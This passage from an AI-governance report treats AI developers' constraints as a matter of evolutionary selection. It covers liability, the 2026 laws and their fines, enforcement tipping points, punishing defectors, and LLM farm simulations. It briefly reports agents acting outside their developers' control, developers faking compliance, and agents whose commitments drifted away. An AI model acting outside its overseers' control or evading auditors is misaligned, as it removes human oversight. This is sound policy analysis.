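Insurers also limit what they cover. A flaw shared by every copy of a model could bring thousands of claims on the same day, and Weil accepts that some risks are too large or too correlated to insure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A developer whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for the harm from its own funds, and a very large loss would exceed them.

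### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to charge developers for disasters that no court could make them pay for afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can afford, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the same conduct created. In simplified form,

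punitive damages = (chance of the disaster × its harm) / chance of a near miss.

Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If the same conduct has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a near miss, the court would award $1 billion for each near miss. The developer then expects to pay $100 million, which equals the expected harm, and it can actually pay a $1 billion award.

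If a near miss has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring, the award rises to $100 billion, and a developer worth $10 billion can't pay that either. The proposal therefore depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. Weil says it can deter large incidents only when they are associated with more likely small ones. If a system behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, there would be no earlier incident for which a court could award damages.

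A developer might also respond by preventing the near misses and leaving the larger danger alone. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes scaling punitive damages by how much the catastrophic risk falls when a developer reduces the smaller harm. The damages would be large if the precautions that prevent small intrusions also made a catastrophic one less likely, and zero if they didn't. This removes the worst incentive, but a court would have to estimate how the two risks are related without any record of catastrophes.

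The court would also need to estimate the probability of the disaster itself. Experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, which would put the award in the example above anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. An award in the billions could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, but a developer facing such an award might not. This resembles Lo and Zhao's upper limit, except that the penalty encourages silence after an incident instead of faked compliance before one.

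Liability also can't cover some of the harm a developer causes. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that if one laboratory's progress leads its rivals to move faster and take less care, holding the first laboratory responsible for the consequences would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core policy problem. Liability has an advantage as a selection pressure, because a liable developer pays for harm even if no regulator thought of the precaution that would have prevented it. But the developer pays only after someone is harmed, identifies who is responsible and sues, and several generations of models may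 pass before then. It therefore seems sensible to use both liability and direct regulation.

### What the law required in December 2026

Some AI laws require developers to disclose what they do, while others restrict what their systems may do. A developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing accurate documents about an unconstrained product. Such a law therefore affects selection only if customers, investors, insurers or courts act on those documents, whereas a restriction affects selection directly if someone enforces it.

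| Rule | What developers must disclose | What they must do or avoid | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Technical documentation, summary of training content | Have a copyright policy | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | The same, plus information about safety | Address risks of large-scale harm | The same, plus restricted access to the market |
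| California's frontier AI law | Safety framework, serious incidents | Follow their own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety plan, serious incidents | Follow the plan's requirements | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | | Not offer therapy by AI alone | $10,000 per violation |
| White House accord | | Internal controls, outside auditor | None |

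California's law penalises large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them an incentive to promise little. The Illinois law imposes a clear duty to constrain the product, but it mainly protects the people who use it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models have to address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The rules for high-risk AI systems, which would have restricted more products, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

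So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, some about safety and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports on an open letter that urged the EU to use its full range of sanctions. It noted that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. In Lo and Zhao's terms, verification would raise the cost of appearing compliant without being so.

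Political pressure may also make a fine less likely. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump warned the EU it would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

### Europe's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products and keeps strict liability, so a victim must prove a defect and a causal link to the damage, but not that anyone was at fault, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. Courts can also reduce the problem of proof by ordering companies to hand over evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, according to The Legal 500's *Your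 Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

The directive still doesn't cover much of the harm in this report's server example. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for money they lose. The directive probably doesn't cover a model its developer never releases either, because it applies to products on the market or in service.

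National governments have also been slow to adopt the laws needed to put the directive into effect. By June 2026, only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and other countries' drafts differed in ways that could matter in court. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, though a substantial update can bring one under the new directive. AI developers update their products often, so the new directive could soon cover many of them.

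The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament split in October over whether to bring the rules back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. Relying on the Act alone would leave much of the harm done during testing to national negligence law.

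### State laws, federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by the end of November 2026, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other attempts to override them. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI Act in May with a law based on notices, shifting its requirements from constraining AI systems towards disclosure. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

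The White House's March framework also recommends that states not penalise AI developers when a third party uses their product unlawfully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). If Congress adopted that principle, developers would have less reason to make their agents refuse to help with crimes, because refusing would still put them at a disadvantage but would no longer protect them from state penalties. A developer might still be liable if an agent attacked someone on its own initiative.

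The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand. This weaker form of pre-emption looks more likely because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but nobody had published the full text.

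In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so π is zero and the alignment tax remains, unless customers or other AI agents penalise companies that break it. In October, after Anthropic disclosed more incidents, the White House ordered frontier developers to report any known cases of agents acting outside their control and to help repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to mandating anything from AI companies.

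### What a fine can offset

A fine of 3% of turnover with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of 1.5% of turnover, so it can offset an alignment tax of at most that amount. The table compares the fine with losing access to the EU market, for a hypothetical developer that makes 20% of its sales there.

| Sanction | Chance of the sanction | Expected loss, as a share of annual turnover |
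|---|---|---|
| 3% fine | 50% | 1.5% |
| 3% fine | 10% | 0.3% |
| No EU sales for three months | 50% | 2.5% |
| No EU sales for a year | 50% | 10% |
| No EU sales for a year | 10% | 2% |

If computing grows in proportion to revenue, the first fine would more than offset the low estimate of c, 0.01, but only a quarter of the middle estimate, 0.06. A year without EU sales, if equally likely, would more than offset the middle estimate. Neither would offset the high estimate of 0.3.

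A fine offsets less if it comes late. A developer that breaks the rules for two years before a single decision avoids two years of the tax but risks only one fine, so the fine offsets only 0.75% a year. The figures for market access are also upper estimates. A developer that loses its European customers saves the expense of serving them, and during a chip shortage it could sell the same computing capacity elsewhere. It could also leave the EU voluntarily and operate under looser rules.

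Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that suspending a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-off penalty. The table supports him when the suspension lasts more than a few weeks. If Europe accounts for 20% of a company's sales, a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eight weeks of its European revenue.

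The EU's €15 million alternative exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with less than €500 million in sales, so it matters more than the percentage for small developers. For a company with €100 million in sales, it is 15% of turnover. American penalties are weak against large companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

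A daily penalty adds up much faster. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June proposal with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, which is 0.7% of revenue for the larger company and 73% for the smaller one.

### What compliance costs constrained developers

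Constrained developers have to pay for compliance too. They write reports, hire auditors and answer regulators, even if they would have kept the constraint without any law. If unconstrained rivals ignore the rules, these costs add to the constrained developers' disadvantage. With an alignment tax of 2%, compliance costs of 0.3% and an expected fine of 1.5% for rivals that ignore the law, s is about 0.008. If the expected fine fell to 0.2%, s would be 0.021, slightly worse for constrained developers than having no law.

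Many of these costs hardly depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% at one with $50 million. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and may lead some to leave a state. His group has an interest in fewer rules, but a fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

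Lawmakers can exempt small developers, and the June proposal applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such an exemption spares small, careful companies the cost of an audit, but it also gives small, careless ones an advantage over larger competitors, and that advantage grows as the duties become more expensive.

A law can reduce the disadvantage of constrained developers by requiring all developers to do work that constrained ones already do. Suppose the 2% tax includes 1% for testing models before release. If the law requires everyone to test, unconstrained developers also bear that 1%, and s falls from about 0.02 to 0.01 even if no one is fined. Unconstrained developers can still refuse to fix the problems the tests find, so a testing requirement removes only the part of the disadvantage that comes from testing.

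## When selection depends on how common constrained agents are

The fines discussed so far cost each unconstrained agent the same amount however many such agents there are, so they change the selection coefficient s equally at every constrained share, x. If c is 0.05 and the expected fine is 0.02, s is about 0.03 whether constrained agents make up 90% of the population or 10%. The starting share then affects only how long the winning type takes to spread.

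Many charges change with how common constrained agents are. For example, an inspector who can investigate all of ten suspects can't investigate all of a thousand. Selection is then frequency-dependent, and the starting share of constrained agents can decide which type wins.

Constrained agents lose share when s is positive and gain share when it is negative. A fixed alignment tax keeps s the same at every x, the constrained agents' share of the population. If constrained agents do better when they are common, s falls as x rises and crosses zero at a tipping point. Below that point their share shrinks towards zero, and above it their share grows towards 100%, so the population has two stable states. If constrained agents do better when they are rare, s rises with x. Their share then grows when it is below the point where s crosses zero and shrinks when it is above, so it settles there and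 both types persist.

### A penalty that grows with the constrained share

*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) gives a reason why a penalty might grow with x. Authorities see few violations and rely on businesses to report one another. In the paper's model, a law-abiding business gains by reporting a partner that breaks the law, but a lawbreaker keeps quiet because an investigation would expose it too. A lawbreaker is therefore more likely to be reported when more businesses obey the law.

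Suppose each unconstrained agent deals with one random partner per generation. Constrained partners report half the violations they see, and a sanction takes 40% of an agent's fitness. The average loss among unconstrained agents is then 0.5 × 0.4 × x, or 0.2x. More generally, let π stand for this average loss, with π = kx. Constrained agents have fitness 1 − c and unconstrained agents 1 − kx, so the two are equal at

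x = c/k.

With c = 0.05 and k = 0.2, the tipping point is 25%. A field that starts with 30% constrained agents reaches 90% in about 55 generations, while one that starts with 20% falls to 10% in about 40.

A regulator that finds some violations without a tip-off adds a fixed charge to the one that varies with how common constrained agents are. If it catches 5% of violators this way, the tipping point falls from 25% to about 16%. If it catches more than 12.5% this way, the fixed charge alone exceeds c and there is no tipping point.

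Reporting works badly when violators deal mainly with each other, as smugglers do. It also fails when potential witnesses don't share the law's aims. Acemoglu and Jackson's example is duelling, which Louis XIII outlawed in France in 1626. He and Louis XIV executed officers for it, but officers still fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign.

### A regulator with a limited number of cases

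A tipping point can also appear when nobody reports anyone. Suppose a regulator can identify every violator but has only enough staff to sanction 10% of the population in each generation. Each sanction reduces an agent's fitness by 30%, and c is 0.05.

Let v be the share of violators, 1 − x. While v is below 10%, every violator loses 30%. Above that, each violator's chance of a sanction is 0.1/v, so the average loss is 0.03/v, which equals c when v is 60%.

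| Violators | Chance of a sanction | Average loss | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| 30% | 33% | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 60% | 17% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Compliance holds while violators make up less than 60% of the population and collapses above that threshold, although the regulator does the same amount of work in both cases. The collapse is slow at first because s is small. A constrained share of 35% would take almost 150 generations to fall to 10%, or about 36 years with three-month generations. Developers who noticed that violations had become profitable could drop the constraint much sooner.

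*The tax evasion social multiplier* (Galbiati and Zanella, 2012) measured this kind of congestion using audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy, where more evasion stretches local auditors further. It found that an initial €100 increase in concealed income grows to about €300 once everyone has responded. If each round of responses is a constant multiple of the one before, that multiple is about two thirds. A tipping point requires a multiple above one, so the result suggests strong amplification but no runaway collapse. The effect also lasts only until the authorities adjust their auditing resources.

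A limited enforcement budget doesn't always produce a tipping point. *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026) models people who copy whichever strategy does better, paying or cheating. With a fixed enforcement budget, the model never has two stable states, however large the fine. The result differs from the example above because a given budget in this model buys the same chance of catching each cheater no matter how many there are. An automated test that every AI model has to take might work like that. An investigation that occupies lawyers and engineers for months would be closer to the capped regulator. Automating inspections could therefore remove the tipping point, provided the regulator can also sanction everyone it catches.

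In the model used by Meacci and colleagues, the tipping point returns when fines are large enough and the enforcement budget is a share of the taxes people pay. A regulator funded by licence fees from compliant AI developers would have the same weakness. With a fine of 30 years' tax, restoring compliance takes 1.56 times as much enforcement effort as maintaining it, and this ratio approaches 2.78 as fines grow. Larger fines reduce the effort needed for both tasks, but they also create the risk that compliance will collapse. These figures depend on rates of imitation and dropping out that Meacci and colleagues took from an earlier model.

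### Rewards first, penalties later

The capped regulator imposes penalties worth 3% of the field's fitness per generation. If a government spent the same amount on rewards for constrained agents, each would receive 0.03/x, which exceeds c while x is below 60%. Rewards therefore work best when constrained agents are rare, and they leave a mixture of both types. Penalties work when x is above 40%. A government that used rewards when x is below 50% and penalties when it is above could make constrained agents gain at every share without spending more.

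*First carrot, then stick* analyses this kind of policy for cooperation in groups. If the budget is too small, neither rewards nor penalties work at intermediate shares of constrained agents. In the example here, a budget of 2% would make rewards effective when fewer than 40% of agents are constrained and penalties effective when more than 60% are, so a field that started with few constrained agents would get stuck at 40%. This assumes that rewarding an agent costs as much as penalising one by the same amount. Public contracts reserved for constrained agents could serve as the reward, if the government can tell which agents qualify.

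### Standards, lobbying, trust and scarcity

Customers, competitors and lobbyists can also make s depend on x. There is little evidence of these effects in AI, and most of them are inferred from economic reasoning.

| Source of dependence | Constrained agents do better when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | common | Tipping measured in groups of language models, but for choices that cost nothing |
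| Political support for binding rules | common | Reasoning only |
| Careful buyers leave after accidents | common | Reasoning only |
| Frightened buyers switch to safer sellers | rare | Reasoning only |
| Users stop checking safe products | rare | Reasoning from models of user trust |
| Price premium for scarce safety | rare | Reasoning only |

Certification costs each agent less when more agents share its fixed costs. Suppose a scheme lowers the whole field's fitness by 1% and certified agents share the loss equally. Each loses 0.01 if all agents join, but 0.10 if only a tenth do. If the constraint itself lowers fitness by another 0.02 and a flat fine lowers violators' fitness by 0.04, constrained agents gain ground only when they make up more than half the field. A standard can also become a condition of doing business, for instance if most software refuses connections from uncertified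 agents. But a certificate that almost everyone holds no longer helps a seller stand out.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) observed tipping among AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired copies of a language model at random and asked each for a name. Both copies gained points if their answers matched and lost points otherwise. Once a group had settled on one name, the researchers added agents that always gave another. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5% to 40% across studies.

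These thresholds are little evidence of where a safety standard would tip, because the names were equally good, but a constrained agent bears c in every generation. The added agents also never gave up or ran out of money, whereas a constrained developer might. The experiment does show that the tipping point can differ enormously between models, so a threshold measured in one population of agents may be useless for another.

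Lobbying could add another tipping point. A developer that already keeps a constraint loses little from a law requiring it, and the law burdens rivals that don't. Suppose legislators act only when constrained developers make up most of the industry, and the resulting law reduces violators' fitness by 10%. With c = 0.05, s is 0.05 while constrained agents are in the minority and about −0.06 once they are in the majority. But a constrained developer gains less from the law when few unconstrained rivals remain, and it may leave the lobbying to others.

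An accident's effect on s depends on which customers leave. If every AI company loses the same proportion of its sales, s doesn't change. Verisk's insurance exclusions have roughly this effect because they make no exception for careful developers. Suppose safety-minded buyers would add 8% to demand for constrained agents, but accidents drive away a fraction of them equal to the unconstrained share. The added demand is then 0.08x, where x is the constrained share, so with c = 0.05 constrained agents are favored only above a tipping point of 62.5%. If accidents instead send those buyers to constrained sellers, constrained agents do best when unconstrained agents are common.

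Trust can also make users careless. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers, in which users choose when to adopt an AI system and how often to monitor it. If users check less because most systems are safe, an unsafe developer can profit from their inattention, and safe and unsafe developers may both persist. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) suggests a partial remedy. In its model, users who trust AI only where regulators are effective can sustain both effective regulation and safe development, as long as regulating doesn't cost too much.

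A premium for safety falls as the supply of constrained agents grows. If the premium gives them an advantage of 0.08(1 − x) and c is 0.05, their share settles at 37.5%. If the earlier penalty of 0.2x also applies, they gain ground at every share. The premium would offset c while constrained agents are rare and few partners report violations, and the penalty would offset it once they are more common.

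### Why the date of a law matters

The capped regulator succeeds if its law takes effect when 30% of agents are violators and fails if 70% are. At s = 0.05, the share of constrained agents takes about 51 generations, or 13 to 51 years, to fall from 90% to the tipping point of 40%. At s = 0.20, it takes about 12 generations, which could be as little as three years. A temporary peak in the alignment tax could therefore use up most of the time available for passing the law.

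A government that acts late can still succeed by temporarily increasing enforcement. If 70% of the population are violators, a regulator that can sanction 20% of the population would need about ten generations to bring violators below 60%, after which a capacity of 10% would be enough. With a capacity of 12%, just above the minimum, the same recovery would take about a hundred generations. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) argues that raising the chance of punishment in this way can reduce the total amount of punishment, because a field with few violators needs few sanctions. Without a tipping point, a temporary measure only postpones the decline, as in Lo and Zhao's simulations, where alignment eroded after rewards and penalties ended.

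If the regulator can't expand, it can concentrate on one group at a time, as Kleiman (2009) describes in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. Suppose 80% of agents are violators and the regulator sanctions only those in one quarter of the field. Half of the violators there now face a sanction, for an average loss of 0.15, three times c. Once they comply, the regulator moves to the next quarter. In the meantime, violators elsewhere face no penalty and can take customers from everyone in the first group, so the method is safer if the groups serve different markets.

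A late law can also start with a mild constraint. Acemoglu and Jackson find that a sudden strict law can backfire because it turns so many people into lawbreakers that few are left to report violations, while gradual tightening can change behaviour. Gradual tightening also helps the capped regulator. Even if every agent is a violator, each loses 0.03 on average, so the regulator can enforce a constraint that makes compliant agents lose 0.02. Once most agents comply, it can tighten the constraint by another 0.02. This takes longer, and the early steps may offer little protection.

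Weakening a law is risky for the same reason, because the damage may not show at first. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models a society that lowers its fines little by little. Crime hardly changes until the fine falls below a critical value, and then it jumps. Restoring compliance takes a fine higher than that value. A government that watched only the violation rate would see no reason to stop cutting fines until crime had already jumped.

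A single decision could also push the AI market past a tipping point. The calculations above assume that shares change gradually, but a few models can handle most of a market's usage, as on OpenRouter. Suppose constrained agents hold 60% of a market under the capped regulator, and one developer's model accounts for half of them. If that developer drops the constraint in its next release, violators rise from 40% to 70% in one generation, and the regulator can no longer sanction enough of them to give compliant agents the advantage.

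## Agents that punish defectors

A regulator that can't sanction every violator could leave some of the punishment to other agents. Agents that hire, supply or connect to one another meet far more violators than an inspector does, and each can refuse to deal with them. But refusing business costs money, so selection acts on the habit of punishing as well as on the safety constraint.

### Who pays for the punishing

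If punishment always makes agents lose more than they save by breaking a rule, they do better by following it, whatever the rule is. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Agents could enforce a ban on attacking outside systems, but they could also enforce a ban on talking to auditors.

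An agent can also keep the constraint but leave the punishing to others, which makes it a second-order free rider. Suppose 2% of an agent's partners are defectors, it deals with one partner per generation, and punishing a defector reduces its growth by 10% in that generation. Punishers then grow 0.2% less per generation than agents that keep the constraint but never punish. At that rate, punishers would take about 1,100 generations to fall from 90% of the population to half. Eventually there would be too few of them to deter defectors.

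One answer is to punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish them, and so on forever. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, call this cogent but say it "seems like a mathematical trick". Their model relies instead on imitation, with people copying partly what brings higher payoffs and partly what is common. Without punishment, copying the majority preserves a rule that lowers its followers' payoffs only if such copying has more than half the weight in people's choices. Once nearly everyone keeps the rule and punishes, only mistakes need punishing, so punishers lose very little. If people make mistakes 1% of the time and a punisher loses a third as much as the person punished, copying the majority needs a weight of only about 0.3%. Developers who install a screening rule because everyone else has one might keep it for the same reason.

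Another answer is to pay for punishment in advance. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares this with punishing afterward, in a game for groups of five. Each player can put 1 unit into a joint project, which triples it and divides it among the other four. Peer punishers wait for the result, then pay 0.7 to fine each free rider 0.7. Pool punishers pay 0.7 into a fund beforehand, as people pay for a police force, whether or not anyone free rides.

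When everyone contributes, peer punishers earn 2 each and pool punishers only 1.3. But in such a group nobody can tell a peer punisher from a player who would never punish, whereas anyone can see who has paid into the fund. If punishers also fine those who haven't paid into the fund, pool punishment takes over in the long run and is very stable. If they don't, peer punishment prevails but repeatedly breaks down. Both results require that players can sit the game out, because free riders win when everyone has to take part.

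In the experiment reported in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose pool punishment, a shared fund for punishing defectors, when it also punished second-order free riders, who don't contribute to the fund. According to *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015), pool punishment rarely emerged in earlier models of very large populations, but a matching fund that rewards cooperators can start it and then fade away. For AI developers, the equivalent of pool punishment would be a jointly funded inspection body, with penalties for developers who don't pay their share.

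### Refusing to trade

In Chassang's beer economy, agents punish each other by refusing to trade. A hops farmer and a barley farmer meet at random, and if either refuses to trade, neither makes any beer. Let h be the share of its beer that an agent sends to people instead of investing. Here h corresponds to c.

Plain altruists share and trade with anyone. A selfish agent that joins them finds as many trading partners as they do but invests everything instead of sharing, so it spreads.

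Simple enforcers share, and trade only with agents that share. A selfish newcomer among them finds no partners. But an agent that shares but trades with anyone does just as well as the enforcers, because nobody checks whom it trades with. Such agents can become common by chance, and selfish agents can then trade with them. Enforcers could also require their partners to refuse selfish agents, but the same problem would recur, because an agent could drop that requirement unnoticed.

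Chassang's norm enforcers close this gap by refusing to partner with any agent that lacks one of their rules, including the rule to refuse. An agent that weakens any of its rules loses its partners, so a population of norm enforcers resists rare defectors of every kind. The rule to refuse contains the endless chain of punishment that Henrich and Boyd doubted. People may find such a rule unnatural, but a developer could put it in an agent's instructions.

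Human groups also had an advantage that these agents lack. In Boyd, Gintis and colleagues' *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), groups that punish defectors cooperate better and therefore do better than other groups. Chassang points out that sending beer to people does nothing for the agents, so even a perfectly disciplined population grows more slowly than a selfish one.

### The two-thirds threshold

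Let u be the selfish share of the population, with norm enforcers making up the rest. Selfish agents accept everyone, but only other selfish agents accept them, so they make beer in a fraction u of their meetings and invest all of it. Enforcers make beer in a fraction 1 − u of theirs and invest 1 − h of it. The fitnesses are

selfish agents: u

enforcers: (1 − h)(1 − u).

Enforcers gain ground when their share, x = 1 − u, is above

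1/(2 − h).

At h = 0.5 the tipping point is two thirds, and at h = 0.06, the middle estimate of c given earlier, it is about 52%. It never falls below half, however small h is, because the two sides don't trade with each other and the larger side therefore has more partners.

| Enforcers' share | s at h = 0.5 | s at h = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −3.5 | −7.5 |
| 67% | 0 | −0.9 |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.4 |
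| 50% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.90 |

These coefficients are far larger than any estimated so far, because an agent without a partner produces nothing. A plain altruist with h = 0.5 has an s of 0.5, whatever its share of the population. An enforcer in a 10% minority has an s of 0.94, because it also turns away nine out of ten potential partners.

### Why repeated mutation defeats enforcers

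A population that resists one defector at a time may still be taken over if several appear together or one spreads by chance. At h = 0.5, selfish agents need to reach only a third of the population before selection spreads them through the rest, while enforcers starting from nothing need to reach two thirds.

For a population of N agents that replaces one at a time, Chassang derives the probability that the descendants of a single newcomer take over completely:

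one selfish agent among enforcers: 1/(2 − h)^(N−1)

one enforcer among selfish agents: ((1 − h)/(2 − h))^(N−1).

With ten agents and h = 0.5, the first is 2.6% and the second is about 0.005%, 512 times smaller. If such newcomers keep appearing, very rarely and equally often on both sides, the population spends only 0.2% of its time as enforcers. With h = 0.06, it spends 36% of its time as enforcers.

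Both the imbalance and the wait grow with the population. Among 100 enforcers with h = 0.5, a lone selfish agent takes over with a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. If changes really are rare, the theorem is therefore a poor guide to what happens within any period a planner cares about. Frequent changes are the practical danger, because they can produce enough defectors at once to reach a third of the population. Chassang also thinks equal rates of change are an optimistic assumption, since an agent can weaken or forget a principle in many more ways than it can rediscover one.

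### A hundred farms run by language models

Chassang tested these ideas with 100 farms, each managed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in ten runs of 100 rounds. Each agent had a short list of principles about what to value, which was also its only memory. Before trading, agents saw their partners' principles. Each round, new farms replaced 40 of the 100, and agents that invested more beer were more likely to win a new farm and pass on their principles.

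The principles also changed. Each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole list to add what it had learned, such as which seeds grew best.

All agents in a run began with the same list of rules. Altruists had to send people at least half their beer. Enforcers also had to reject partners who did not commit to sending at least 40%. Norm enforcers had to follow both of these rules and reject partners without a similar screening rule.

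| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Simple enforcement raised the amount people received by 44%. The norm enforcers' extra rule then reduced production by 17% and gave people only 60 more units, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who cared only about how much beer people received might reasonably use just the simple rule.

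Sharing collapsed in all three groups, to an average of about 6% in the last twenty rounds. Agents' commitments to sharing grew weaker or more conditional, or notes about seeds and growth displaced them. Few agents became openly selfish. At the end, agents were still rejecting a sizeable fraction of trades, although the sharing that these rejections were meant to protect had mostly disappeared.

Rewriting, rather than selection, may be the main cause of that collapse. If the list has ten places and each is equally likely to be rewritten, any one principle has a 2.5% chance of disappearing each round, and only 8% would survive 100 rounds. The full revisions remove more. Chassang doesn't report a run that kept the same rewriting but assigned new farms at random, which would show how much of the loss came from competition. He chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to save money, and a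 developer that locked an agent's principles would see much less drift.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

The norm enforcers' weakness is that they keep sharing and refusing trades when they are losing. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers do neither until they are common. In the mathematical version, they behave exactly like selfish agents while they make up less than half the population. Above half, they trade only with each other but still keep all their beer. They start sharing it when they reach 1/(2 − h) of the population, or two thirds when h is 0.5, and share more as their proportion grows.

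Pragmatic enforcers are never less fit than selfish agents. While they are a minority, the selection coefficient s is zero, so they can become more common only by chance. Once they are a majority, exclusion gives them an advantage. If the population contains only these two types, and agents switch type very rarely and equally often in each direction, pragmatic enforcers make up the whole population at least half the time.

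Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a related 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, in which group members punish cheaters together. Pragmatic enforcers go further by suspending the constraint itself as well as the punishment.

Chassang used a milder version in the simulation. These agents sent people half their beer if their partner had promised to share and 30% otherwise. They applied their full trading rules only when the population had sent people more than 40% of its beer in the previous round. Below that, they required only that a partner send something.

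| Starting principles | GPT-6 Luna, ten runs | Qwen3-8B, ten runs | GPT-5-mini, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 34.4% | 42.1% |

The figures are the share of beer sent to people. With GPT-6 Luna, pragmatic enforcers gave people 4,334 units, 25% more than norm enforcers did, and completed about the same fraction of trades. The order was the same for all three models, except that norm enforcers did worse than simple ones when Chassang altered the rewriting procedure for GPT-5-mini.

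Sharing still declined under the pragmatic rules, but more slowly. The pragmatic agents' lead may come partly from the set-up, which gave them more reminders of the goal than the other agents had. Three of their five principles mentioned sending beer to people, and their prompts reported how much the population had sent.

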